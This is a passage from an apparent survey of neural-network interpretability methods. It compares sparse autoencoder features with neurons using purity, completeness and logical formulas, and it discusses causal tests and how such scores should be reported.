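SAE features detected chemical groups much better than neurons did in a study of molecules, especially groups that few molecules contain. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) examined SMI-TED, a model that reads a molecule as a string of characters and represents it as 768 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE with 6,144 features on these numbers, allowing 80 active features per molecule. They then compared the best feature with the best neuron by F1 for each of 14 chemical groups.

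| Chemical group | Share of molecules | F1 of best feature | F1 of best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 |
| Acetylenic carbon | 0.8% | 0.933 | 0.079 |
| Cyanamide | 0.1% | 0.667 | 0.030 |

Part of the gap may come from how often the units fire. A unit that fires on half of all molecules, including every nitrate, has a purity of only 0.002 as a description of nitrates. The average feature fires on 80/6,144, or 1.3%, of molecules, which is much closer to the share that are nitrates. There are also eight times as many features as neurons, so the best feature is more likely to score well by luck. Neither difference explains a perfect score, since a feature that fired on a random 1.3% of molecules would have a purity of about 0.001. The exact scores may rest on few molecules, though, since 0.933 and 0.667 match 14/15 and 2/3, fractions that small counts often produce.

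The advantage disappears when a classifier can combine many units. Cohen and colleagues used each set of units to predict whether molecules are toxic. The area under the purity–completeness curve was 0.606 with features and 0.603 with neurons, not a significant difference. But only 19 features contributed significantly to the prediction, compared with 213 neurons. The SAE added no information about toxicity, but it concentrated the existing information in fewer units, which helps anyone who wants a short formula.

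Features also had no advantage in Arora and colleagues' study of subject–verb agreement. Zhang and colleagues compared features with the original activations on photographs of ten classes of object, and the original activations did better. A weighted sum of the original activations reached an F1 of 0.998. The best ANDs of features reached 0.897 in Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K highest-scoring features active on each input, and 0.752 in ReLU SAEs, where a feature is active whenever its score is above zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the sum's weights to the labels and scored it on the same photographs they used for fitting. Still, the SAEs seem to have made some information about the classes harder to extract.

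### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, an SAE spreads one concept over several features. Suppose an SAE has no general dog feature. In a dataset with 100 dogs, one feature fires only on the 40 terriers, another only on the 35 hounds and a third only on the 20 spaniels. Each has a purity of 1, but the highest completeness is 0.40. Joining them with AND would cover nothing, because no dog belongs to two of these groups. Joining them with OR would cover 95 dogs, still with a purity of 1.

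Real splitting can be far more extreme. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of tokens as concepts. They took the set of tokens on which a small SAE, with about 4,000 features, represented a given letter. Then they searched an SAE with about 65,000 features for fragments, meaning features with at least half of their tokens in that set. With 40 active features per token, the typical letter had 579 fragments, which together covered only 75% of the set. An OR can repair splitting in principle, but an OR of 579 features is too long to be a readable description.

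Absorption makes a general feature miss some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a dog feature fires on every dog in a set of 100 except the 20 poodles, because a poodle feature fires on those instead. Training favours this because it penalises or limits the number of active features, and the poodle feature can carry the information that a poodle is a dog. The dog feature's completeness falls to 0.80 while its purity may stay high, so someone who looks only at the images that activate it would not notice the missing poodles. Combining the two features as "dog OR poodle" covers all the dogs again.

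In one of Zhang and colleagues' SAEs, the main feature for the letter "s" has a purity of 0.76 and a completeness of 0.77. It misses 682 of the test tokens that start with "s". Another feature, which fires on "st" anywhere in a token, absorbs 306 of them, including "stasis". Combining the two features with OR would raise completeness to about 0.87. But 44% of the tokens on which the second feature fires, such as "RestController", don't start with "s", so purity would probably fall.

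Zhang and colleagues checked 7,067 absorbing features and found that, as in this case, none lay inside the general feature it replaced. About half of their tokens didn't start with the relevant letter. Absorption is also spread across many features. In the large SAE with 40 active features, the average letter had about 79 absorbing features, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

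Allowing more active features reduces absorption but makes each feature broader. In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features, the absorption rate was 22% to 32% with 20 to 40 active features per token. No Top-K SAE with 160 or more exceeded 2.4%. The purity of a letter's main feature fell from 0.80 with 40 active features to 0.42 with 160 and 0.16 with 640. At 640, the feature for one letter fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. No setting in this series gives a single feature that is both pure and complete.

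### Small coalitions joined with OR

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, search for ORs that are short enough to read. They trained SAEs on the outputs of image models such as CLIP. The target sets came from two collections of annotated photographs, one of birds with traits such as a striped belly, and one of everyday scenes with object labels. For each trait or object, their method builds a coalition of up to three features:

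1. It scores every feature against the target set with F-beta and picks the best one.
2. It removes the images which that feature covers from the target set.
3. It scores every feature against the remaining target, and adds the best one with OR.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the coalition is full or a new member no longer raises the coalition's F1 on the original target set.

Because of the second step, images that an earlier member already fires on don't count in favor of a new feature. Picking the three features with the highest individual scores would often give three nearly identical ones.

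Klotz and colleagues choose members with a low β, such as 0.5, to favour purity. Because members are joined with OR, later ones can add images that the first one misses but can't remove its mistakes. Suppose 100 images show striped bellies. Feature Q fires on 60 of them and on 60 other images. Features P, R and S each fire on a different 30 of the 100 and on nothing else. Q has the highest F1, at 0.55 against 0.46 for each of the others. But a coalition that starts with Q keeps its 60 mistakes, so its F1 can't exceed 0.77 even if the other members cover every striped belly. With β = 0.5, P scores 0.68 and Q only 0.52. The method then picks P, R and S, which together have a purity of 1, a completeness of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95.

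Coalitions matched the annotations better than the best single feature in all four kinds of SAE tested on CLIP, for both birds and scenes. A β of 0.5 usually gave the best match. A larger SAE offers more chance matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. This means the gain isn't just from having more combinations to choose from. All the coalitions scored well below a linear classifier trained on the original activations, so three features recovered only part of what the image model represents about a trait.

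More features didn't always improve the match to the annotations. For birds, the match peaked at 512 features in one kind of SAE and at 256 in another. Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change a single trait or remove an object, and checked whether the right coalition switched on or off. Among Top-K SAEs trained on birds, larger ones matched the annotations better but responded much worse to these edits. The researchers recommend SAEs of moderate size.

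### Large groups of pure features

A group of features can have low purity even if every feature in it has high purity. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a small transformer that plays a game of sorting shapes into four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to a hidden rule. The concepts were the four shapes and four buckets that the player can choose. For each concept, Tan and colleagues selected every feature whose purity reached a set minimum and joined these features with OR. They measured the group's completeness on 10,000 decisions, for minimums from 0.30 to 0.98.

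The result is a curve showing the group's completeness at each level of purity required of its features. If the area under the curve is 1, the group is complete at every level.

| Concepts | Area under the curve | Completeness at a minimum of 0.8 | Purity of the group at a minimum of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

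Every feature in the groups used for the last two columns has a purity of at least 0.8, yet the groups' average purity is 0.617. The features in a group often fire on the same correct decisions but on different wrong ones. For example, suppose ten features all fire on the same 80 correct decisions, and each fires on 20 different wrong ones. Each feature has a purity of 0.80, but their OR covers 80 correct decisions and 200 wrong ones, for a purity of 0.29.

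The curve leaves this out, and it makes the buckets look better than the shapes. Combining the table's average purity and completeness into an F1 score reverses the order, giving about 0.75 for shapes and 0.68 for buckets. The SAE's training also rewarded features for predicting the player's moves, which include the choice of bucket, so some of the completeness for buckets came from that training objective. The stopping rule that Klotz and colleagues use guards against groups like these because it checks the whole coalition's F1 after every addition.

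### Concepts as intersections of features

AND deals with the opposite problem, features that are too broad. Zhang and colleagues organise an entire SAE around it, using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that groups objects by the attributes they share. In outline, it works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, and mark where each feature fires.
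2. For a given concept, find every feature that fires on all of its members.
3. Join those features with AND. The cover is the smallest set that AND can produce without losing a member of the concept.
4. Do the same for other sets of inputs, and order the covers by which contains which. The result is a concept lattice, with broad covers at the top and narrow ones below.

Two concepts share a place in the lattice if the features that fire on every example of one are the same as those that fire on every example of the other. A concept has an exact description only if the cover in step 3 contains only examples of that concept.

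Real features have too many gaps for this to work as stated. Hardly any useful feature fires on every token that starts with a given letter, so step 2 finds almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a feature if it fires on at least 70% of the concept. But step 3 is then no longer safe, because different features miss different members. They illustrate this with a concept that has five members, numbered here from 1 to 5:

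| Formula | Members covered | Other inputs covered | Purity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| b | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| c | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| a AND b AND c | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

All three features pass the 70% test, but their AND fails it. The losses grow with more features. If ten features each missed a random 20% of a concept, their AND would keep only about 11% of it.

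Zhang and colleagues call it a self-miss when a concept's own description covers less than 70% of the concept. Joining every accepted feature with AND produced self-misses for 99% of letters in ReLU SAEs and 84% in Top-K SAEs. They then used only the accepted feature that fires on the fewest inputs (feature c in the example). Self-misses fell to between 2% and 4% on the letters, photographs and sentences from reviews.

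This second reading keeps completeness high but lowers purity. The chosen feature had both a purity and a completeness of at least 0.7 in only 5% of 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter. In the most common case, it covered nearly all of the letter's tokens (a median of 97%) but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, which implies a purity of about 0.36. The extra tokens tend to have the letter near the start. For instance, the feature for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox".

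On a third reading, between these two, the procedure starts from the smallest accepted feature and adds others with AND only while F1 improves and the formula still covers 70% of the concept. This is a standard greedy search for a short formula, and it seems the most sensible of the three for anyone who wants a usable description rather than a complete map of the SAE.

### Sets that only an AND picks out

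An AND of features can isolate a concept that no single feature can. In a ReLU SAE, each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. One boundary can separate a cluster at the edge of the data, but not a cluster surrounded by others. Several boundaries together can enclose a surrounded cluster, just as several straight cuts make a polygon. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a finite dataset, some AND of ReLU features can exactly isolate a concept if and only if no other input lies in the concept's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every member.

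The proof allows any features, but a trained SAE may not have the right ones. In a test on artificial data, the best single ReLU feature for a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.405, and an AND of seven features reached 0.887. On photographs of tench, a kind of fish, F1 rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five.

An AND can even describe a class that the SAE never saw in training. When Zhang and colleagues left all photographs of tench out of the training data, the best AND in a ReLU SAE described tench with a purity of 0.94 and a completeness of 0.61. The features, learned from other classes, excluded nearly everything else but also more than a third of the tench.

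Features from Top-K SAEs need to be combined with AND less often. For 12 of the 15 concepts tested (ten classes of photograph and five star ratings for reviews), the best score came from a single Top-K feature. Only the highest-scoring features in a Top-K SAE can fire, so whether one fires already depends on the scores of the others. When the training data included tench, one Top-K feature described them with an F1 of 0.98.

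On Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues also looked for useful ANDs without starting from a human concept. They took 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and asked a language model to describe the tokens on which both fired. For 37 pairs, the description reached an F1 above 0.7 on new tokens. Fourteen of these combined the two features' meanings in the obvious way. For example, a feature for ancient peoples and places and a feature for words meaning "outdated" both fired on words like "fossil" and "antiquity". In another 16, the AND captured only part of what the features had in common.

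The remaining seven were more surprising, because the language model identified nothing in common between the two features. In one pair, one feature fired on forms of "add" and the other on verbs of arranging and sorting. Their AND covered verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete", with an F1 of 0.94. These F1 scores come from samples with a fixed mix of tokens, which favours broad descriptions, so they would probably be lower on the full vocabulary. Six of the 120 pairs had no describable pattern in common, even though some fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance. AND NOT did much worse than AND, with good descriptions in only 1% to 4% of cases.

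Combinations of human concepts gave mixed results. No single feature in any of the SAEs matched "starts with a space AND has a capital letter" with an F1 above 0.7, but in 36% of the SAEs an AND of two features did. For two-letter prefixes such as "st", the AND of the features for "starts with s" and "has t in second place" almost never reached that level. When two features both match their concepts poorly, their AND can't be much better.

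### Describing features in structured languages

A formula over numbered features still needs a description of each feature, which a language model usually writes in free text. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the free text with a small formal language. It has three kinds of basic term. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches anything in a category, such as colours. These terms can follow one another, so a time followed by the symbol "p.m." describes a feature that fires on "5 p.m.". The language also has a vertical bar for OR and a context condition that acts like AND, as in "a colour, in a text about politics", but it has no NOT.

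Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe SAE features of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B in this language and in free text, using two existing methods for the free text. GPT-4o-mini also judged the descriptions. For detection, it judged which texts fit a description, and for fuzzing, whether the particular tokens that activate the feature fit. The other four measures are from FADE. The table shows averages over three sets of features.

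| Measure | Semantic regex | Free text (max-acts) | Free text (token-act-pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Detection | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| FADE purity | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Semantic regexes scored lower than the better free-text method in 17 of the 18 comparisons behind this table, so Boggust and colleagues are too generous in concluding that regexes are as accurate as free text. When the feature's firing is the target set, clarity reflects purity, and FADE purity, despite its name, reflects completeness. Regexes nearly matched the better free-text method on clarity, and their largest loss was on FADE purity. They seem to be about as pure as good free text but to leave out more of what the features respond to.

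The regexes were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters against 139 for the better free-text method. When Boggust and colleagues generated descriptions of the same feature from different samples of text, the regexes were identical 34% of the time, while descriptions from the better free-text method never were. This consistency makes it easier to spot two features that do the same thing. The number of parts in a regex also gives a rough measure of a feature's complexity, and the average number rose from early layers to late ones.

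In one study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of features, written as either regexes or free text, and wrote phrases that should activate each feature, plus one near miss that shouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, the feature's activations separated the phrases from the near misses at least as well when participants had read the regex as when they had read the free text. One free-text description said that the phrase "expected to" indicates anticipation, while the regex named only the words. A participant who read the free text wrongly assumed that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase wouldn't count. Short descriptions could also mislead people. Many participants who were given only the field "days of the week" wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly because it responds to days within full sentences. All 12 features had accurate descriptions in both formats,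 so the study compares how well people understand good descriptions, not how often each method produces one.

Free-text descriptions are harder to produce for weather data, where neither people nor language models can easily see what a feature's activations on a map have in common. *SAE-Xplainers* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2026) describes each feature with a set of weighted rules over measured variables. Each rule joins conditions with AND, such as low humidity and little rain. The set predicts that the feature is active if the satisfied rules hold more than half of the total weight, so a single satisfied rule may not be enough, unlike a clause in a DNF formula.

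Porta and colleagues tested the rules on SAE features from ClimaX, a weather model, after training it further to forecast fires and to detect tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers. The rule sets predicted whether a feature was active with about 93% accuracy for the fire model and 85% for the storm model. Rules for neurons were less accurate, by about 22 percentage points for the fire model and 9 for the storm model. This direct comparison favours features, but it doesn't show whether rules describe them better than free text would, because the researchers had no free-text descriptions to compare.

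The accuracy figures are a poor guide to purity over the whole map. Only 4 of 4,096 features are active on each patch, so the average feature is active on about 0.1% of patches. If a rule set were right on 93% of active patches and 93% of inactive ones, its purity over the whole map would be about 1%. The actual purity is probably higher, because Porta and colleagues took their inactive examples from places near the active ones, where the two are harder to tell apart.

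They also checked the rules against what scientists know about fires. Of the rule sets for the 100 features most specific to fires, 46% included a known risk condition, such as dry air, and 2% included the opposite of one. For neurons, the figures were 33% and 16%.

### What happens when a phrase gets longer

Formulas over features assume that a feature which fires on a concept keeps firing when the concept appears in a slightly different phrase. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", perhaps with new ones for the colour. For 200 nouns, they added up to five adjectives one by one and recorded which features were active on the noun each time. Their measure of instability is:

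lost-latent rate = (features active on the bare noun but not in the longer phrase) / (features active on the bare noun)

If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 10 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", the rate is 0.20. In an artificial setting with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs had come close to the hoped-for result, where the features active on a combination are the union of those active on each part. Bolik and colleagues found that with real phrases, the active set changed much more than the meaning did. Top-K SAEs can't pass this test once all K places are full, because every feature that switches on forces another to switch off.

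They also asked whether words in the same human category, such as birds, activate similar sets of features. They grouped words by the overlap between their feature sets, measured as intersection over union. These groups matched human categories no better than groups based on the model's original activations. Within a category, the overlap had almost no relation to people's judgments of how typical each member is, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

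Instability hurts AND formulas much more than OR formulas. Suppose each of three features for "shovel" has a 90% chance of staying active when someone adds an adjective, independently of the others. An AND of the three would still cover the phrase 73% of the time, and an OR would cover it 99.9% of the time. A search that scores formulas only on bare nouns would not detect this difference.

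## Does a high score show what the network computes?

A formula that stays accurate on longer phrases may still explain little about how the network reaches its answers. Purity and completeness measure how much two sets of inputs overlap in one dataset. Neither depends on what the network does with the units in the formula, so a formula can score perfectly even if those units have no effect on the output.

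### A perfect score for an unused neuron

Suppose neurons D and E both fire on all 100 dog images in a set of 1,000 and on none of the others. The network outputs "dog" exactly when D fires. E has no effect on the output because every connection leaving it has a weight of zero.

| Formula | Purity | Completeness | Dogs still recognised with its neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
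| E | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| D AND E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A search based on scores alone provides no basis for choosing D over E. Adding more images won't help as long as the two neurons fire together. Even a formal proof of the kind Prophecy attempts wouldn't distinguish them, because the network does answer "dog" whenever E fires.

The unused neuron can even score higher. If D misses 5 of the 100 dogs, the network misses them too, and D's completeness falls to 0.95 while E's stays at 1. Using the network's answers as the target set instead of the true labels would rank D above E, because E fires on five images that the network doesn't classify as dogs. But this fails when the two neurons always fire together.

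Named concepts have the same problem. If boats and harbours always appear together in the probing dataset, "boat" and "harbour" get equal scores as descriptions of a neuron, whichever one the neuron responds to.

Overlap is enough for some purposes. A chemist who wants to find nitrates in a database can use Cohen and colleagues' SAE feature, which has an F1 of 1.000, whether or not the chemistry model uses that feature for anything. E flags pictures of dogs as well as D does, at least until a new kind of image makes one fire without the other. But someone who wants to stop the network from answering "dog" has to find D.

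### Different formulas for the same inputs

Several formulas can describe a class about equally well even if the network uses all the units in them. Bach (2025), in *Subgroup Discovery with Small and Alternative Feature Sets*, turns the search for such rivals into a problem of its own. Given a first description, the task is to find another that covers as nearly as possible the same inputs but drops at least a set number of the features used before. A third description has to differ in this way from both earlier ones, and so on. The score to maximise is:

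similarity = (inputs that both descriptions cover or both leave out) / (all inputs)

Bach distinguishes these competing explanations from descriptions that cover different parts of the data. If two formulas each cover a different half of the dogs, they complement each other and can be joined with OR. They compete if they use different neurons to cover the same dogs, and reporting only one could then mislead a reader, especially if the features are correlated.

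Bach looked for five alternatives on each of 27 datasets, with at most three features per description. The more features an alternative had to drop, the less it resembled the original and the lower its quality. Quality fell most between the original and the first alternative, and the later alternatives were about equally good. Part of that first fall comes from the search method, which chose the original for its quality and the alternatives for their similarity to it. Still, a user may have several reasonable alternatives to choose from.

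The similarity score can be high even for a poor match when the description covers few inputs. In the earlier dog example, A AND NOT C covers 95 of 1,000 images and neuron B covers 120, with 56 in common. They disagree on 103 images, so their similarity is 0.90, although their intersection over union (IoU) is only 0.35. A formula that covers nothing would be slightly more similar to A AND NOT C than B is, at 0.905. Bach chose this score because it suits the solver, and also reported IoU, which was lower but followed the same pattern.

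A simple check that follows from this work is to exclude a formula's neurons and search again. If the new formula scores almost as well, the first score is weak evidence that the network relies on the first formula's neurons.

### Changing the input

One way to go beyond measuring overlap is to change an input so that a formula becomes true or false, and check whether the network's answer changes as expected. Mu and Andreas did this for neurons in the last hidden layer, where the weight between a neuron and a class shows which answers the neuron makes more likely. They picked neurons whose formulas suggested a mistake and edited inputs by hand.

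| What the neuron responds to | Change to the input | Change in the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" in the second sentence | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | From "implied" to "contradicted" |
| Words related to "couch" in the second sentence | "Near a couch" added | From "implied" to "contradicted" |
| Water that isn't blue | Water in a swimming hole turned blue | From "swimming hole" to "grotto" |
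| Ice and igloos, among other things | Igloo pasted into a corridor | From "corridor" to "clean room" |

In both language examples, the correct answer after the change was that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so the formulas had helped find real errors. However, Mu and Andreas present selected examples and don't report how often such edits fail.

The blue water also changed the answers of other networks trained on the same scenes, while the igloo changed only the answer of the network Mu and Andreas had studied. They suggest that the first error comes from a bias in the training data and the second is peculiar to one network. The first result also shows a limit of the method. A neuron in one network can't cause an error in another, so the blue water must affect the other networks through their own neurons. In the original network, too, it may act through neurons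 other than the one studied, since it changes many activations at once. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as proof of causation, or the lack of a formula as proof that a network doesn't represent a concept.

NeuroLogic's grounding step has a similar limit, since masking words shows what turns a neuron off but not what the neuron does. If D and E respond to everything in the same way, no edit to an image could separate them, and telling them apart requires changing the neurons themselves.

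### Switching off groups of neurons

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that affect its predictions, without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the model's most likely next token:

influence = | activation × slope |

The slope is the rate at which the log probability of that token changes as the activation changes. Neuron E's slope is zero, so its influence would be zero however strongly it fired. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into communities.

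They then tested the communities on new prompts by setting activations to zero. They measured the effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after, which is zero if nothing changes. A community explains a prompt, within a chosen set of layers, if it passes three tests:

| Test | Neurons switched off in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
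| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All feed-forward neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All feed-forward neurons outside the community | At most 0.2 |

The last two tests exempt a few neurons that are influential on more than 20% of prompts. Layer necessity is meant to stop communities from passing the sufficiency test too easily. If a prompt doesn't depend on the chosen layers, any group of neurons in them would seem sufficient.

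The community that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an" shows how to combine these tests with purity and completeness. The full community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". If all 20,339 prompts are the target set, "the prompt ends in *an*" has a completeness of 0.997. This target set consists of inputs on which the neurons affect the prediction, rather than inputs on which a neuron fires.

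Shilov and colleagues also tested the description in the other direction by sampling 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. For the six neurons described earlier, the median KL divergence was 4.99 for community necessity and 0.053 for sufficiency, so a typical prompt passed both tests easily. The exceptions included phrases like "to give you an", where the next word is easy to predict anyway.

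Testing the six neurons one at a time would have been misleading, because the others compensate for the loss of any one. Yet keeping just one of the six reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. A researcher who switched off the predicates of a formula one by one might similarly conclude that none of them mattered. Other communities lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

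Across the whole model, communities of up to 128 neurons explained 10.3% of prompts in at least one layer. That figure combines results from six settings of the clustering algorithm, and the best single setting reached 5.7%. A single community explained at least four layers for 8.7% of prompts, and at least twelve for 3.3%. Even then, the explanation covers only what those layers contribute to the prediction. The method could also have missed communities, since it uses only the last token of a prompt and its results depend on the data and the clustering settings.

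A smaller experiment by Shilov and colleagues gives direct evidence that how strongly a neuron fires is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. The first 10,000 communities explained 9.9% of prompts when they selected neurons by influence, and 2.7% when they selected neurons by activation strength alone. Shuffling the members of the influence-based communities gave 2.9%, so grouping neurons that fire strongly together worked no better than grouping influential neurons at random.

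### Removing and amplifying groups of features

The same question arises for SAE features that fire together. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran prompts such as "The capital city of China is" through Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a candidate module.

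A group that fired together didn't necessarily have much effect on the prediction. For most prompts, removing any one of two or three groups changed the prediction much more than removing any other group. These groups often corresponded to a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital of".

Deng and colleagues then tried to change the model's answer by removing one group and amplifying another. When they removed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". When they instead removed the "capital" group and amplified the "language" group, it answered "Chinese". They worded these prompts differently from the ones in which they had found the groups. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

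| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs, e.g. to the past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, using only the most influential feature of each group lowered the three rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. Much of the effect therefore came from one feature, but a formula of length one would still leave out part of what the model uses.

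Removing a group should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. Removing the country groups left the model's accuracy at 100% on other countries and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Removing the verb groups was less selective and lowered accuracy on all three tasks from 100% to between 63% and 73%.

The features' descriptions were a poor guide to these groups. No feature in the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some features for the word "beautiful" had descriptions about Scotland. A formula built by searching the descriptions for "Spain" would have left out the features that mattered.

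The success rates may be lower for groups found automatically, because Deng and colleagues chose and sometimes combined groups by hand, partly based on the effects of removing them. They also used different rules for different tasks. Amplifying a group shows that it can produce an answer, but removing it gives stronger evidence about whether the network normally uses it.

### Sufficient sets of concepts

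Causal tests can also use named concepts. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define two kinds of explanation for a network's answer to one image:

- An abductive explanation is a smallest sufficient set. The answer stays the same if its concepts remain and all others are erased, and no concept can be dropped from the set.
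- A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer.

Suppose a network answers "ship" as long as "harbour" remains or "boat" and "sea" both remain. The abductive explanations are {harbour} and {boat, sea}. The contrastive ones are {harbour, boat} and {harbour, sea}, because changing the answer requires removing "harbour" and at least one of the other two. The abductive explanations correspond to the clauses of a DNF formula, "harbour OR (boat AND sea)", but the formula describes what keeps the answer the same rather than which images have these labels.

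To erase a concept, Canizales and colleagues translate the network's activations into those of CLIP, which handles both images and text. CLIP turns the concept's name into a direction, and they remove the translated activations' component in that direction. They then translate the result back and run the rest of the network on it.

Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the network's answer stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts, there are too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring a concept never changes the original answer to a different one, so a single test with all the others erased is enough. The assumption would fail if, for example, restoring "road" changed the answer from "ship" to "lorry". They report evidence that the assumption is reasonable for their networks.

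Their measure of coverage is closely related to completeness. The target set is a behaviour, such as all the cat photographs that a network classifies correctly. Coverage is the share of those photographs for which at least one of a few chosen explanations holds, which is equivalent to joining the explanations with OR. For each of the four behaviours in their main results, at least one erasure method reached full coverage with five or fewer explanations, while other methods needed up to ten.

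An explanation with high coverage may also hold for other behaviours, which would make it less pure. Canizales and colleagues checked for this by pooling several behaviours. Each explanation then covered a much smaller share of the images, which suggests they were fairly specific.

Causal tests don't remove the problem of rival explanations. For photographs of lakes that one network mistook for pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets of concepts per image. Some sets were also strange. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the most widely applicable explanations for farmland, and one explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The network may rely on something odd in these images, or the directions for the concepts may be inaccurate. Erasing one concept can also weaken others. One erasure method first rebuilds the activations from a few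 concepts. For some networks, this step alone often changed the answer, so Canizales and colleagues didn't use the method on those networks.

### What a report of purity and completeness should state

A score depends on the formula, the dataset, the threshold and the list of concepts, and changing any of these can change the score while the network stays the same. A new dataset may have a different base rate, or may separate concepts that always appeared together in the old one. A new threshold changes which inputs count as firing. A longer list of concepts can produce a different formula, since formulas can only use concepts on the list.

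A reader needs the following to interpret a score:

- **The target set.** The report should state whether it is a class, the network's answers or the inputs on which a unit fires, because swapping the target and the cover swaps the two measures.
- **The counts.** For A AND NOT C, these are 95 images covered, 100 dogs, 77 in both and 1,000 in total. They are enough to calculate purity, completeness, the base rate, F1, IoU and WRAcc.
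- **The inputs.** The report should state whether they are images, pixels or tokens, and what the researchers left out. Mu and Andreas, for example, analysed only language neurons that fired on at least 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs.
- **The threshold.** Scores at a few nearby thresholds would show how much depends on the choice.
- **The language and the search.** This means the concepts, the connectives, the limit on length and the number of formulas compared, along with scores on new inputs to guard against chance findings. Connectives can hide length. Mu and Andreas had one that replaced a word with an OR of the five words closest to it in meaning, yet a formula with "neighbours of *couch*" looks no longer than one with "couch".
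- **The best rival.** A second formula that uses different units shows how far the first one stands out.
- **Any causal test.** The report should state which units or concepts the researchers changed, how they changed them, and what happened when they changed the whole group as well as each member.

Without a causal test, a description should report only the overlap. In the dog example, the counts support the statement "A fires without C on 77 of the 100 dog images" but not "the network recognises dogs by A and the absence of C".
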